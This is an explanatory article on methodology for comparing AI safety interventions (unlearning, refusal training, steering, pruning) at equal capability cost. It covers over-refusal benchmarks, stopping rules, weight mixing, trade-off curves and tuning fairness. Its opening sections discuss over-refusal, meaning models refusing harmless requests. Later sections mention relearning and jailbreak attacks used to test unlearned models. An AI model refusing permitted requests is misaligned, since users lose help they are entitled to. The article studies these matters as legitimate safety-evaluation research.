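Over-refusal tests can miss damage to a model's knowledge. Röttger and colleagues count any direct attempt to answer as compliance, however inaccurate. A model that has lost much of its knowledge through unlearning or pruning can therefore get a perfect score even if it answers every question wrongly. Comparisons that limit over-refusal also need to set a minimum for accuracy or answer quality.

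*OR-Bench* (2024) is a newer and much larger test. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes it as having 80,000 automatically generated prompts in ten categories, a smaller set of hard prompts, and a set of toxic prompts that a model should refuse. A judge sorts responses into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, and both kinds of refusal count. Automatic generation makes it harder to be sure that a prompt is harmless. *OR-Bench* reports that a judge could label a question about which stock-trading methods are illegal as toxic because it contains the word "illegal". A judge with this fault, if used to filter prompts, would remove the ones that are most useful for detecting over-refusal.

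*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) combines the two tests by averaging the refusal rate on 962 OR-Bench prompts with the rate on 214 XSTest prompts. Each XSTest prompt therefore counts about 4.5 times as much as an OR-Bench prompt, so two methods with the same average may refuse quite different numbers of requests.

Older tests are also becoming too easy. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) ran six current models on ten public prompt collections and found the classic over-refusal tests close to saturated. As with older knowledge tests, a moderate change may then go unnoticed unless the test includes requests nearer the boundary of what a model should refuse. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 19 models on 141 prompts from biological research that are nearer this boundary. A well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of the time on a separate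 set of 15 prompts that have no legitimate research purpose.

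## Bringing every method to one fixed budget

Suppose a comparison allows each method a 2-point drop on MMLU. At their usual settings, one method might lower the score by half a point and another by six. Researchers can bring both to the limit by strengthening each intervention gradually until the drop reaches 2 points, or by applying it in full and weakening it afterwards.

### Stopping at the limit

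A stopping rule has five steps:

1. Choose the cost measure, the limit and the checking interval before the first run.
2. Strengthen the intervention bit by bit, for example with more training steps or more pruned weights.
3. At each interval, save a checkpoint (a copy of the model) and measure its cost.
4. End the run once the cost is clearly over the limit, and keep the last checkpoint inside it.
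5. Measure the safety gain of that checkpoint.

The 0.1% loss limit in the CIR experiments was a rule of this kind.

The kept checkpoint usually leaves part of the budget unused, and fast methods tend to leave more unused than slow ones. Suppose capability cost grows with the square of the number of steps, and researchers check it every 20 steps. If a method hits the limit at step 39, its last valid checkpoint is at step 20, which uses only 26% of the budget. If a method hits the limit at step 999, its last valid checkpoint is at step 980, which uses 96%. If the safety gain is proportional to the number of steps, the fast method loses almost half of its possible gain, and the slow one loses 2%.

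Keeping the first checkpoint past the limit overshoots the budget instead. A method that hits the limit at step 21 would end up at step 40, with 3.6 times the allowed capability cost. Returning to the last valid checkpoint and continuing with a shorter interval between checkpoints fixes both problems.

Capability cost can also fall later in a run, once an unlearning method's retain term starts to repair the damage. A run that ends the first time it crosses the limit would miss this recovery. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) avoids the problem by running gradient ascent and NPO for ten full passes over the data. It then keeps the model from the last pass that scored above 0.8 on facts related to the forgotten ones. If none did, it keeps the highest-scoring one. This fallback gives every method a result, but a result chosen this way is over budget, so it isn't comparable with the others.

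A stopping rule equalises capability cost only if every method gets the same limit. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) stopped each unlearning run when the loss on WikiText reached a limit, but the limit differed between methods. RMU raised that loss by 21% and lowered MMLU accuracy from 65.1% to 52.8%. RMU combined with CIR raised the loss by 0.6% and left MMLU accuracy at 64.1%. Both reduced accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions to about 28%, so the combination is clearly better despite the unequal limits.

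Two methods that reach the same loss may still differ on other measures of capability. Xiao and colleagues also tested their own technique, MCU, which aims unlearning at the less prominent directions in a model's activations. Adding MCU to plain RMU left the rise in loss almost unchanged at 20% but lowered MMLU accuracy by 3.5 points.

### Methods that never reach the target

Some comparisons require a minimum of forgetting as well as a maximum cost. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, taught two small models the birth cities of invented people and then tried to make them forget 48 of these cities. A checkpoint qualified if it met three conditions:

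- accuracy on the forgotten cities was at most 15%, where guessing gives about 8%;
- accuracy on the cities to be kept was at least 80% of its original value;
- perplexity on ordinary sentences had risen by at most 20%.

Kaleem checked every 20 or 40 steps and kept the earliest checkpoint that qualified. With gain and capability loss roughly fixed, Kaleem could then compare the methods on a third property, such as how quickly the knowledge returned.

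Several methods never qualified. On GPT-2 Small, two of three NPO runs qualified, but the third forgot enough only after perplexity had passed the limit. Gradient difference failed in the same way. RMU did worse. In three configurations, accuracy on the cities it was meant to forget was still at least 99% when perplexity passed the limit.

NPO, gradient difference and RMU all failed at first on the other model, Qwen3-0.6B. Kaleem then let RMU train for up to 1,500 steps instead of 600, and it qualified at step 1,000, with 14.9% accuracy and a 19.5% rise in perplexity. Kaleem raised the perplexity limit to 35% for NPO and gradient difference. All three NPO runs then qualified, one with a rise of only 6%, but gradient difference still failed.

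A higher limit gives a method a larger budget, unlike extra training steps, which only give it a better chance to use the same budget. Kaleem therefore reported the NPO models separately. These models relearned the cities much more slowly than the RMU model. The larger budget alone doesn't explain this, since the NPO run that stayed within the original limit also relearned more slowly.

Kaleem's protocol excludes methods that don't qualify. That makes sense for comparing models that have forgotten equally well, but a comparison of safety gains at a fixed capability cost should include them. RMU gained at most about one percentage point on GPT-2 within the perplexity limit, and leaving out that result would make RMU look untested when it had failed.

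### Scaling the strength afterwards

Researchers can change a steering coefficient without any training, so they can search for the highest one that stays within the budget. They start with a range from zero to a coefficient that is clearly too high, and test the midpoint. If its capability cost is within the budget, they repeat the test in the upper half of the range. Otherwise, they use the lower half. Ten tests narrow the range about a thousandfold.

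This search relies on cost rising steadily with strength. If cost rises, dips and rises again, the search may settle on the wrong crossing, so a few measurements across the whole range of strengths should come first.

For a method that changes the weights, researchers can scale the change itself, as described earlier for refusal training. Under the small-change rule, a method that reached gain G at cost C would then have a gain of

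G · √(b / C)

after scaling to budget b. Suppose method A blocks 90% of harmful requests for a loss of 18 points, and method B blocks 60% for a loss of 8. Scaled to a 2-point budget, each would block 30%. The published figures look very different, but by this rule the methods are equally good, because G/√C is the same for both. Researchers would still have to test the scaled models.

### Weight mixing and "unlearning with control"

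In 2024, Wang and colleagues turned this kind of scaling into a procedure for comparing unlearning methods, which they named "unlearning with control". It mixes the weights from before and after unlearning:

θ(α) = (1 − α) · θ_original + α · θ_unlearned,

with α between 0 and 1. At α = 0 this is the original model, and at α = 1 it is the fully unlearned one. The formula is equivalent to multiplying the weight change by α.

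They measure both retained and forgotten knowledge with a score called extraction strength. Take a question whose reference answer has n tokens. Give the model the question and the first k tokens of the answer, and let it continue by always choosing the most probable next token. If k is the smallest number of tokens after which it reproduces the rest exactly, then

extraction strength = 1 − k/n.

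A model that needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer scores 0.75. The average score should stay high on the retain set and become low on the forget set. Wang and colleagues compared five candidate scores by attacking unlearned models in four ways, including jailbreak prompts and further training. They chose this one because its values before and after the attacks were the most consistently related.

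The calibration step looks for the largest α at which the mixed model keeps more than a share τ of the original retain score:

ES(retain set, θ(α)) > τ · ES(retain set, θ_original).

They set τ to 0.90 for Llama-2-7B and 0.95 for the smaller Phi-1.5, searched for α by repeated halving, and compared the mixed models by their extraction strength on the forget set. Adjusting each method's training settings could in principle achieve the same match, but they found that results jumped unpredictably between settings and that retraining took a lot of compute. Mixing needs no further training, and the scores changed fairly smoothly with α.

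These are the results for Llama-2-7B when the forget set was 5% of TOFU:

| Method | Retain score, unmixed | Forget score, unmixed | Retain score, mixed | Forget score, mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| NPO | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.40 |

Before unlearning, the scores were 0.83 on the retain set and 0.77 on the forget set. The KL penalty in the second row discourages changes to the model's predictions on the retain set.

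Before mixing, gradient ascent has a perfect forget score. After mixing, its forget score is 0.70, which means it has removed almost nothing. NPO is slightly worse than gradient ascent at forgetting before mixing and far better after it. Mixing raised NPO's retain score by 0.22 and its forget score by only 0.02.

Wang and colleagues attribute gradient ascent's poor result to excessive unlearning. Its forget score reached zero early in training, but the method kept raising the loss and damaging the model. To restore the retain score, mixing then had to undo most of the weight change, including the part that had caused the forgetting.

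Because α can't exceed 1, mixing can weaken a method but can't strengthen it. When Wang and colleagues lowered τ to 0.4, the other methods ended with retain scores of 0.31 to 0.35. NPO stayed at 0.54 because it didn't do enough damage to use up the budget.

### Testing the calibration

The methods are only approximately matched. With τ = 0.90, the mixed models should have retain scores just above 0.745, but scores across the six methods in this experiment range from 0.71 to 0.78. RMU kept 86% of the original score and gradient ascent kept 94%, so RMU lost more than twice as much.

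This is partly because the published search procedure returns the last α it tried, even if that value failed the test. Returning the largest α that passed would keep every method within the budget without extra computation.

The mismatch is too small to explain the reversal. With τ lowered to 0.6, gradient ascent had a retain score of 0.47 and a forget score of 0.16. A straight line between this result and the one at τ = 0.9 gives a forget score of about 0.62 at NPO's retain score of 0.72, far above NPO's 0.11. The true curve may not be straight, but it would have to bend sharply to bring gradient ascent's forget score down to NPO's.

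A more serious problem is that the reversal doesn't always hold. Wang and colleagues tested two models with three sizes of forget set, and gradient ascent still beat NPO after calibration in three of the six cases. They suggest that gradient ascent sometimes wins because it overfits to the exact wording of the forget set. This explanation fits the two Phi-1.5 cases, where NPO did better on rephrased questions, but not the third case, where Llama-2-7B had to forget 1% of TOFU. There, gradient ascent also did better on rephrased questions, scoring 0.02 against NPO's 0.17 (lower is better).

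NPO's good result in the table also depended on giving the retain term a weight of 20. With the commonly recommended weight of 1, its calibrated forget score was 0.61, not much better than gradient ascent's. The experiments are therefore good evidence against ranking methods by raw forgetting, but weak evidence that NPO is generally better than gradient ascent.

The result of mixing also depends on when training stopped. For the variant with the KL penalty, mixing after two passes over the data instead of five lowered the forget score from 0.10 to 0.02 and raised the retain score. Calibrating only the final model can therefore understate what a method achieves within the budget. Mixing several checkpoints from each run and keeping the best would come closer to the method's true trade-off curve.

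Another objection is that the mixed model isn't the one a method's developers chose. If they meant to release the unmixed NPO model, which has a retain score of 0.50, the calibrated result describes a different model. This matters little if they can release the mixture instead, which Wang and colleagues recommend as a practical option. But any test of relearning or jailbreaks then has to use the mixture, because results for the unmixed model may not carry over.

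In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) object that unlearning with control relies on one score, extraction strength, for both forgetting and usefulness. They ranked it first among twelve measures of forgetting and don't dispute its reliability, but they say it leaves out privacy and the fluency of answers about forgotten topics. It is also a narrow measure of lost capability, because a model that gives a correct answer in different words can score low, and TOFU's questions about invented authors can't reveal a loss of coding ability.

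A lower forget score also stops being better beyond a certain point, and a score near zero may be a sign of too much unlearning. Unlearning usually aims for a model that behaves as if it had never seen the data, and such a model would still give the right answer some probability. Kaleem trained never-taught models for comparison, and all the unlearned models in that study gave the forgotten city a far lower probability than the never-taught models did. That difference could reveal to an outsider that someone had tried to remove the city.

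Two 2025 papers that share authors with the original study reuse the procedure. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* uses it to choose training settings. It allows a 10% loss for Phi-1.5 and 5% for Llama-2-7B and describes these as the original defaults, but the original study allowed 5% for Phi-1.5 and 10% for Llama-2-7B. *GRU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calibrates models to keep 85%, 90% or 95% of their retention. It replaces extraction strength with two of TOFU's own scores, one for general utility and one for how closely the model's answers resemble those of a model that never saw the forget set. This partly answers the objection to relying on a single score.

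### Mixing in steering, pruning and refusal training

For steering, mixing and scaling are the same thing. Adding a fixed vector v to a layer's activations is equivalent to changing that layer's bias, a set of weights that the layer adds to its output, by v. Mixing the weights with factor α therefore adds αv. When steering removes a direction r, the mixed version removes only part of it:

x − α · (x·r) · r.

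Scaling the vector leaves a gated method's threshold unchanged, so researchers may need to search over both.

For pruning, mixing turns each removed weight w into (1 − α)·w instead of zero. The alternative is to restore the lowest-ranked removed weights completely and leave the others at zero.

Whether restoring or mixing works better depends on how unequal the pruned weights are. Suppose two pruned weights each contribute 1 unit of gain and 1 unit of cost. Restoring one of them leaves a gain of 1 at a cost of 1. Under the small-change rule, halving both changes instead gives the same gain at a cost of only 0.5. Now suppose the first weight contributes 10 units of gain instead of 1. Pruning only that weight gives a gain of 10 at a cost of 1, while mixing both to the same total cost gives a gain of about 7.8. Mixing is therefore a reasonable choice when the pruned weights matter about equally,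 and restoring the lowest-ranked ones is better when a few weights provide most of the gain. If developers retrained the model after pruning, the remaining weights will have adapted to the gaps, and restoring the old ones could do harm.

Refusal training changes the weights, so the mixing formula applies directly. The budget should include over-refusal, which a retain score like TOFU's would not measure. The main difficulty is choosing the original model. It should be the checkpoint from just before safety training, but many developers train a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests in the same stage. The checkpoint before that stage may not follow instructions well, so mixing it back in could increase the capability cost instead of reducing it. If so, researchers would have to train several versions with different shares of safety examples and keep the safest one within the budget.

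## Comparing whole trade-off curves, or costs at equal safety

A comparison at a 2-point budget is most useful to people who can accept losing about 2 points of capability. Other readers need results at their own limits, which researchers can't all know in advance. Researchers can instead publish each method's whole trade-off curve, or measure how much each method reduces capability at a required level of safety.

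### Building a curve

Researchers first drop every dominated point, meaning one that another point beats on one measure and at least matches on the other. The trade-off curve drawn from the remaining measured settings is a staircase. As the allowed capability loss grows, the best safety gain stays level, then jumps when a better setting falls within the limit. Joining the points with straight lines gives a smoother curve, but it assumes the method can achieve results that nobody has measured.

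The points on a trade-off curve can come from many training runs or from one. Vasilev, Herold and colleagues (2025), in *Unilogit*, varied the learning rate of their unlearning method, and *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) varied the weight of the retain term. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RULE*, plotted successive steps of a single run. This takes less compute but follows only one path, and a model trained at a lower learning rate might have forgotten as much while losing less capability.

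A curve built only from mild settings doesn't help someone who can accept a large loss of capability. Shkabrii and colleagues therefore widened each method's range of settings until the resulting models ranged from barely changed to reaching the target level of forgetting. They added settings wherever a small adjustment changed the results sharply.

### Dominance and crossing curves

One method dominates another if, for every point on the second method's trade-off curve, the first method has a point that is at least as safe and loses no more capability. The first method is then at least as safe at every limit on capability loss, so the comparison doesn't depend on which limit the reader sets.

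Papers more often report that their method is "Pareto-optimal", which is a much weaker claim. It means only that no other point in the comparison dominates the method's point. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) lists four such points for one of its tests on TOFU. Lower is better in both columns:

| Method | Perplexity on retained text | Leakage of forgotten content |
| --- | --- | --- |
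| DPO | 1.24 | 99.9% |
| SELU | 1.29 | 92.9% |
| GraphSU | 3.27 | 46.8% |
| GRU | 79.1 | 38.1% |

DPO is Pareto-optimal because it has the lowest perplexity, though it removed almost nothing. GRU is Pareto-optimal because it has the lowest leakage, but its perplexity on text it should have kept is more than 60 times DPO's. The paper's most useful statement is that GraphSU, the method it proposes, has the lowest leakage under every perplexity limit from 5 to 50, so readers can check whether their own limit falls in that range.

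The same kind of statement works whenever two curves cross, because the crossing matters only to people who would accept a capability loss near or above that point. If two curves cross at a loss of 15 points, a developer who would never accept a loss of more than 3 can ignore the crossing.

Curves may also stay close together at first and then separate. Vasilev and colleagues found this on RWKU, a benchmark for unlearning facts about famous people. Gradient ascent stayed close to their own method until it had badly damaged the model, and the differences between methods were largest at high levels of forgetting.

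### Area and hypervolume

Researchers often want one number per method. The usual choice is the area under the curve up to some largest budget B:

area = ∫₀ᴮ G*(b) db,

where G*(b) is again the best safety gain within budget b. Dividing the area by B gives the average gain over all budgets from 0 to B.

Hypervolume extends this to any number of measures. Researchers choose a reference point that is poor on every measure and compute the volume between that point and the method's frontier. According to *Multi-Objective Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2025), the reference point is usually slightly worse than the worst possible value on each measure. With two measures and a reference point at cost B and zero gain, the hypervolume equals the area described above.

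Hypervolume is popular because a method that dominates another always has the larger hypervolume. *Quality Indicators for Preference-based Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization Using a Reference Point* (2023) calls this property Pareto compliance and notes that few summary scores have it. However, a larger hypervolume doesn't imply dominance, and two methods with the same hypervolume can suit quite different developers.

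Suppose, with invented numbers, that methods A and B have two useful settings each:

| Benchmark points lost | A blocks | B blocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 5 | 60% | 84% |

With budgets from 0 to 10 points, both methods block nothing below 1 point. Their areas are

A: 4 × 50 + 5 × 60 = 500
B: 4 × 20 + 5 × 84 = 500.

Interventions A and B both block 50% of harmful requests on average. But when the budget is 2 points of capability loss, A blocks 50% and B blocks 20%, and when it is 6 points, A blocks 84% and B blocks 60%.

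The tie depends on ending the axis at 10 points. If it ends at 6, the areas are 260 for A and 164 for B. If it ends at 20, they are 1,100 for A and 1,340 for B. Researchers could make either method look better just by choosing where the axis ends.

An area therefore implicitly weights budgets: it counts every budget up to B equally and ignores those above B. This weighting is unlikely to match what any particular developer cares about, and it changes with the cost measure. Raising perplexity from 12 to 24 adds 0.69 to the loss, while raising it from 24 to 36 adds only 0.41, so an area over perplexity weights the two steps equally but an area over loss gives the first more weight.

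It would be more honest to choose the weights openly and compute ∫ w(b)·G*(b) db, with w(b) large for the budgets that matter. This integral is a weighted hypervolume. *Uncrowded Hypervolume Improvement* (2019) notes that weighted hypervolume also respects dominance.

Percentage improvements in area need even more care because they depend on the reference point. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports an area of 0.559 for its full method, 34.4% above the baseline, which implies a baseline area of about 0.416. If a different reference point had reduced both areas by 0.2, the same two curves would have given an improvement of 66%.

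### Seven methods on eight benchmarks

In November 2026, Shkabrii and colleagues published the largest comparison of this kind. They compared their own method, PINT, with six others: gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, RMU, SimNPO (a variant of NPO that doesn't need the original model for reference) and UNDIAL (which trains the model to match its original predictions, but with the tokens to be forgotten made less likely). The eight benchmarks include TOFU, WMDP, news articles, books and poisoned training data. They ran about 2,400 settings, which took roughly 2,000 GPU-hours.

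They rescaled forgetting so that the original model is at 0 and the target at 1. The target is a model retrained without the forget set or, where no such model exists, a known value such as the accuracy of guessing. Utility is a share of the original model's utility. The area is then

∫₀¹ U*(f) df,

where U*(f) is the best utility among all settings that forget at least f. A method that reaches the target without losing any utility has an area of 1.

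PINT's mean area was 0.95, and no other method exceeded 0.90. PINT was best or within 1% of the best on six of the eight benchmarks. The three versions of TOFU were averaged into one value before the mean was taken, so that TOFU wouldn't count three times.

This is much better evidence than a table with one setting per method, since it compares each method's best result at every level of forgetting. But the area gives equal weight to every minimum utility from 0 to 100%, so half the weight goes to minimums that allow a model to lose more than half its utility. Suppose one method reaches 95% of the target without losing any utility but can go no further, while another reaches the full target at 90% utility but achieves nothing at milder settings. The first has the larger area, 0.95 compared with 0.90, but a developer who needs the full target should choose the second.

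One of their charts also rescales each benchmark's areas so that the weakest method gets 0 and the strongest gets 1. This makes small differences readable, but it makes a benchmark where all methods nearly tie look just like one where they differ widely.

Shkabrii and colleagues cap utility at the original model's level, which also affects the area. Without the cap, the surplus that NPO and UNDIAL gained on TOFU by training on some of the test answers could offset real damage at stronger settings. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) similarly treats gains over the original model as harmless side effects or noise, since unlearning is supposed to preserve utility, not improve it.

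The cap removes only part of the advantage. If training on the test answers raises utility by 8 points and the unlearning lowers it by 10, the method still appears to have lost only 2. A utility test with no overlap with the training data would remove the advantage entirely.

### Areas above a minimum

Another way to improve an area measure is to leave out models that nobody would use. Zhang and colleagues' method, RULE, uses reinforcement learning to make a model refuse questions about a chosen person but answer similar questions about others. They compared it with gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO on RWKU, computing areas only from points whose retain score was above a minimum. They tried minimums from 0.4 to 0.7 and regarded any model below 0.4 as collapsed.

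RULE had the largest area at every minimum. The areas of gradient ascent and SimNPO fell to zero once the minimum reached 0.6, but NPO's did not.

The zeros are hard to reconcile with the paper's main results, where gradient ascent has a retain score of 79.8% and SimNPO 76.5%, both above the 60% minimum. The areas may come from different runs, or too few points may have remained above the minimum, since the area is zero when only one point is left. Either way, the zeros are weak evidence that these methods are useless at that minimum.

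The highest minimum, 0.7, also happens to favour RULE. In the main results, the fully trained RULE models have retain scores between 64.2% and 73.9%. With a minimum of 70%, the best of them has a forget score of 27.4% (lower is better, and the original model scores 76.9%). If the minimum were 75%, none of them would qualify, and SimNPO would lead with a forget score of 40.1%. A 75% minimum isn't extreme, since the original model's retain score was 87.6%. Earlier checkpoints of RULE might still qualify, but they would probably have forgotten less.

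### Fixing safety and comparing the cost

The reverse comparison starts from a required safety gain g and finds the cheapest setting that achieves it:

C*(g) = the smallest C(s) among all settings with G(s) ≥ g.

The same curves can be used to compare how much capability each intervention loses at a fixed level of safety. In the invented example, blocking at least 50% of harmful requests lowers capability by 1 point with A and 5 points with B. Blocking at least 80% also lowers it by 5 points with B, but A can't block that many, however much capability is given up.

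The size of an advantage can look quite different depending on whether we compare gains at equal cost or costs at equal gain. Under the small-change rule, cost grows with the square of the gain. If one method achieves 10% more gain than another at equal cost, it reaches an equal gain at 1/1.1² ≈ 83% of the cost, a 17% reduction.

Comparing capability without holding safety equal favours whichever method did the least. For example, Vasilev and colleagues unlearned one seller's product listings from an e-commerce model. MMLU accuracy afterwards was 60.2% with their own method and 60.8% with two rival methods, but the rival methods had hardly made the model forget anything.

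TOFU's safety requirement is a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the forget set. The unlearned model passes if the p-value is above 0.1, meaning the test found no clear difference. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey by the developers of a method called UNLEARN, compares how much utility models keep after unlearning. NPO passed at every size of forget set, but its utility fell sharply as the set grew. FLAT kept its utility but narrowly missed the pass mark. UNLEARN passed with almost no loss of utility. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), the same developers report that UNLEARN was the only method to pass the test and keep its utility on three different models.

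However, a p-value makes a poor requirement because it depends on the number of questions. TOFU's test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions of scores. On the smallest forget set, which has 40 questions, a model can pass with a gap of about 0.27. On the largest, which has 400, the gap has to be below about 0.09. The test is therefore harder to pass on the larger set, even for a method that forgets equally well on both. A fixed limit on the gap would avoid this and also show how narrowly FLAT missed.

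The safety metric can matter as much as the method. Shkabrii and colleagues measured forgetting of the news articles in two ways. When they asked questions about the articles, every method removed at least a third of the model's utility before the model answered as poorly as one retrained without the articles. When they tested whether the model could reproduce the articles word for word, PINT matched the retrained model's level with 91% of utility left, compared with 83% for gradient ascent and 68% for RMU.

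### Equal forgetting and equal cost, different durability

Researchers can also hold both safety and capability loss equal and compare something else, such as how well the unlearning survives a relearning test. Xiao and colleagues did this in May 2026 for their technique MCU, which targets minor directions in the activations. They added MCU to an existing combination of CIR and an unlearning loss called MLP Breaking.

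Their main results had left it unclear how much MCU itself limited relearning. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, relearning raised accuracy by 17.0 points without MCU and by only 5.7 points with it. But unlearning had removed less knowledge from the model with MCU (its accuracy before relearning was 25.9%, against 20.2% without MCU), so it had less to recover.

To settle this, they trained both versions up to the same limit on WikiText loss, saved a checkpoint after every pass over the data, and ran the relearning test on each one. The test trains the model on 80% of the forget set and measures accuracy on the rest. They then picked checkpoints with nearly equal accuracy before relearning:

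| Questions | Method | Before relearning | After relearning | WikiText loss, relative to original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity | Without MCU | 23.6% | 38.9% | 1.0001 |
| Cybersecurity | With MCU | 23.9% | 32.6% | 0.9991 |
| Biology | Without MCU | 23.2% | 29.6% | 1.0007 |
| Biology | With MCU | 22.8% | 25.4% | 1.0005 |

MCU still made the forgetting more durable. On the cybersecurity questions, its advantage in recovered accuracy shrank from 11.3 points to 6.6, so a large part of the original difference came from the unequal starting points. On the biology questions, the advantage stayed at about 4 points.

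WikiText loss hardly changed for any of the four checkpoints, so by that measure they kept their capabilities equally well, but the matched comparison doesn't include MMLU or any written test. MCU also needed 208 training steps instead of 96 to forget as much about cybersecurity. The relearning accuracies come from only about 40 cybersecurity and 30 biology questions, so the size of the differences is less certain than their direction.

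Methods matched on one quantity can still differ on another. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compares an unlearning method called FRP with a rival, SP, that removes the same share of weights. FRP caused more forgetting but also reduced utility more, because removing the weights it selects was a stronger intervention. The paper therefore adds a comparison at equal utility by varying each method's strength. It also checks whether deeper forgetting explains durability. Another method, RMU, caused slightly more forgetting than FRP before relearning, but relearning restored about ten times as much of the lost knowledge, so the depth of forgetting can't explain FRP's advantage over RMU.

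### Which comparison suits which decision

Comparing methods at a fixed level of safety suits a developer who has to meet a safety requirement before release. Suppose a company has decided that a model with public weights may score no better than guessing on hazardous biology. A method that gets only halfway there is no use to the company, even if it doesn't reduce capability at all. The company needs the method that meets the requirement with the least capability loss, and it should count a method that never meets the requirement as failing, whatever the area under its trade-off curve.

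Comparing methods at a fixed capability cost suits a developer with a firm limit on how much capability it can lose. For example, a company that sells a coding assistant might accept a 1-point drop on its coding tests and want the most protection against misuse it can get within that limit. How well a method works at a 6-point drop is irrelevant to that company.

Researchers who publish a method for others to use usually know neither figure. They help readers most by publishing the curve, the settings that produced each point, and the range of capability loss over which their method beats the alternatives. The area under the curve can help them summarise results from many benchmarks, provided they state the range of capability loss it covers and don't present it as a ranking that holds for every user.

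A developer may also have both a safety requirement and a limit on how much capability the model can lose. Whether any setting meets both then matters more than which method ranks first. None of the seven methods would have worked for a developer who needed the model to know no more facts from the news articles than a retrained model would, and who could give up only 10% of the model's utility.

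## Tuning effort, checkpoint selection and measurement error

A trade-off curve contains only the settings that somebody tried. If researchers search 200 settings of their own method and run a rival method at its published defaults, the rival's curve will probably lie below what it can achieve. The new method then looks safer, even when the two are compared at exactly the same capability cost.

### How much tuning can close a gap

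*Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko et al., 2026) measured this effect for LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a few added weights. Of 64 earlier papers on improved versions of LoRA, 46 presented results at a fixed learning rate. Lee and colleagues tuned plain LoRA and nine of these versions separately, on tasks such as mathematics and coding, and the best results of all ten were within 1–2% of each other. The paper that introduced PiSSA, one of the nine, had reported an improvement of about 10% on mathematics word problems. In one of the new experiments, PiSSA's best learning rate was about a tenth of plain LoRA's, so comparing the two at a single rate would have put one at a disadvantage.

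*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) shows how large such a handicap can be. At a very low learning rate, a variant called LoRA-GA solved 64.1% of word problems, while plain LoRA solved 52.8%. LoRA-GA's gradients start about 100 times as large as plain LoRA's, so it learns enough even at that rate. At higher rates, plain LoRA's best score was higher than that of most variants.

Unlearning, unlike LoRA, is a safety intervention, and its results are just as sensitive to the learning rate. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared RMU with gradient ascent plus a KL penalty on a model that takes both images and text. At a learning rate of 0.00001, RMU did clearly better, and gradient ascent seemed to do nothing. At 0.00005, gradient ascent did better by a wide margin.

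They then tuned nine methods separately, and two of the oldest, gradient difference and SCRUB, ranked highest. A newer pruning method that had beaten gradient difference on an earlier benchmark came fifth on one model and sixth on the other. Tuning may not be the only reason for the change, since the two benchmarks also used different data. Equal tuning didn't lead to equal capability loss. On one model, gradient difference lowered accuracy on multiple-choice image questions about retained topics from 72% to 48%, the largest drop among the nine methods.

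### Equal trials, equal compute or equal time

Some recent unlearning studies give every method the same number of trials, such as 27 in OpenUnlearning and 30 in *RepSelect*. This favours methods with few settings to tune. Thirty trials can cover 30 values of one setting, but only about three values each of three settings if every combination is tried. It also favours methods whose trials take longer, because the limit is on the number of trials and not on total running time.

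Methods often get unequal numbers of tuning trials. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) tried 21 combinations of settings for RMU, 12 for NPO and 7 for gradient difference, but ran gradient ascent on a preset schedule because gradient ascent has no settings of its own. Shkabrii and colleagues instead gave every method nine runs in their experiments on one kind of poisoned data. They used all nine gradient ascent runs to try different learning rates.

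Giving each method equal compute for tuning favours methods whose settings take little compute to test. Testing a new steering coefficient requires no training, so the compute for 30 unlearning runs might be enough to test hundreds of coefficients. Equal compute is closer to the choice a developer faces, but it also gives steering more chances to benefit from a lucky measurement.

Comparing methods at equal wall-clock time favours those that can run many trials in parallel, and the result depends on the hardware and code quality. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that limited each unlearning run to about 20% of the time needed to retrain the model. That limit covers the final run but not the search for good settings, which *UnlearningSoup* (2026) describes as a substantial part of the effort unlearning takes in practice.

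The same distinction matters for the times Sondej and colleagues report. One run of their method takes 5 to 20 minutes, while a rival method's whole search takes a median of 5 hours. With 30 trials per search, each of the rival's trials takes about 10 minutes, which is similar to one run of their method. The time saving therefore depends on their claim that their method needs almost no search.

For methods that require training, giving each method the same number of trials is probably the best default, provided researchers also report the compute. They should also check whether the best setting lies at the edge of the range they searched. Chew and colleagues tried learning rates up to 0.00005 for the KL-penalty method on one model, and the highest worked best. On the other model they stopped at 0.00002. The highest rate again worked best, but the model had forgotten almost nothing and the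 method ranked seventh. A wider range might have raised its rank considerably.

*Learning What to Forget* has a milder version of this problem. For TOFU, it gave each method 50 search trials on a small model, then five more on a larger model to tune the learning rate. RMU, which had done poorly in earlier work, scored 85.9 out of 100, against 91.7 for the paper's own method. In both searches, the learning rate chosen for RMU was close to the highest allowed, so 85.9 may understate how well RMU can perform.

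### How precisely a test can measure one point

Suppose a model scores 70% on MMLU and the budget is 1 point. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance error, depends on the number of questions n. If we treat the scores before and after the intervention as independent, the standard error of their difference is

√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / n).

For MMLU's 14,042 questions, this is 0.55 points. But both models answered the same questions, so much of the chance variation in difficulty cancels out. A paired analysis uses only the questions on which correctness changed. If their share is d, the standard error is approximately

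√(d / n),

or 0.19 points when d is 5%. On a test with 500 questions, the two figures are 2.9 and 1.0 points. At the 12% that Singh found to be typical of compressed models, the paired errors would be 0.29 and 1.5 points.

An error in measuring capability loss also causes an error in the safety gain estimated at a given budget. In the first section's invented example, method A blocks about 7.5 percentage points more of the harmful requests for each extra point of capability lost. A 1-point error in its measured capability loss would therefore shift its estimated safety gain by about 7.5 percentage points, nearly as much as its lead over B at the 6-point budget.

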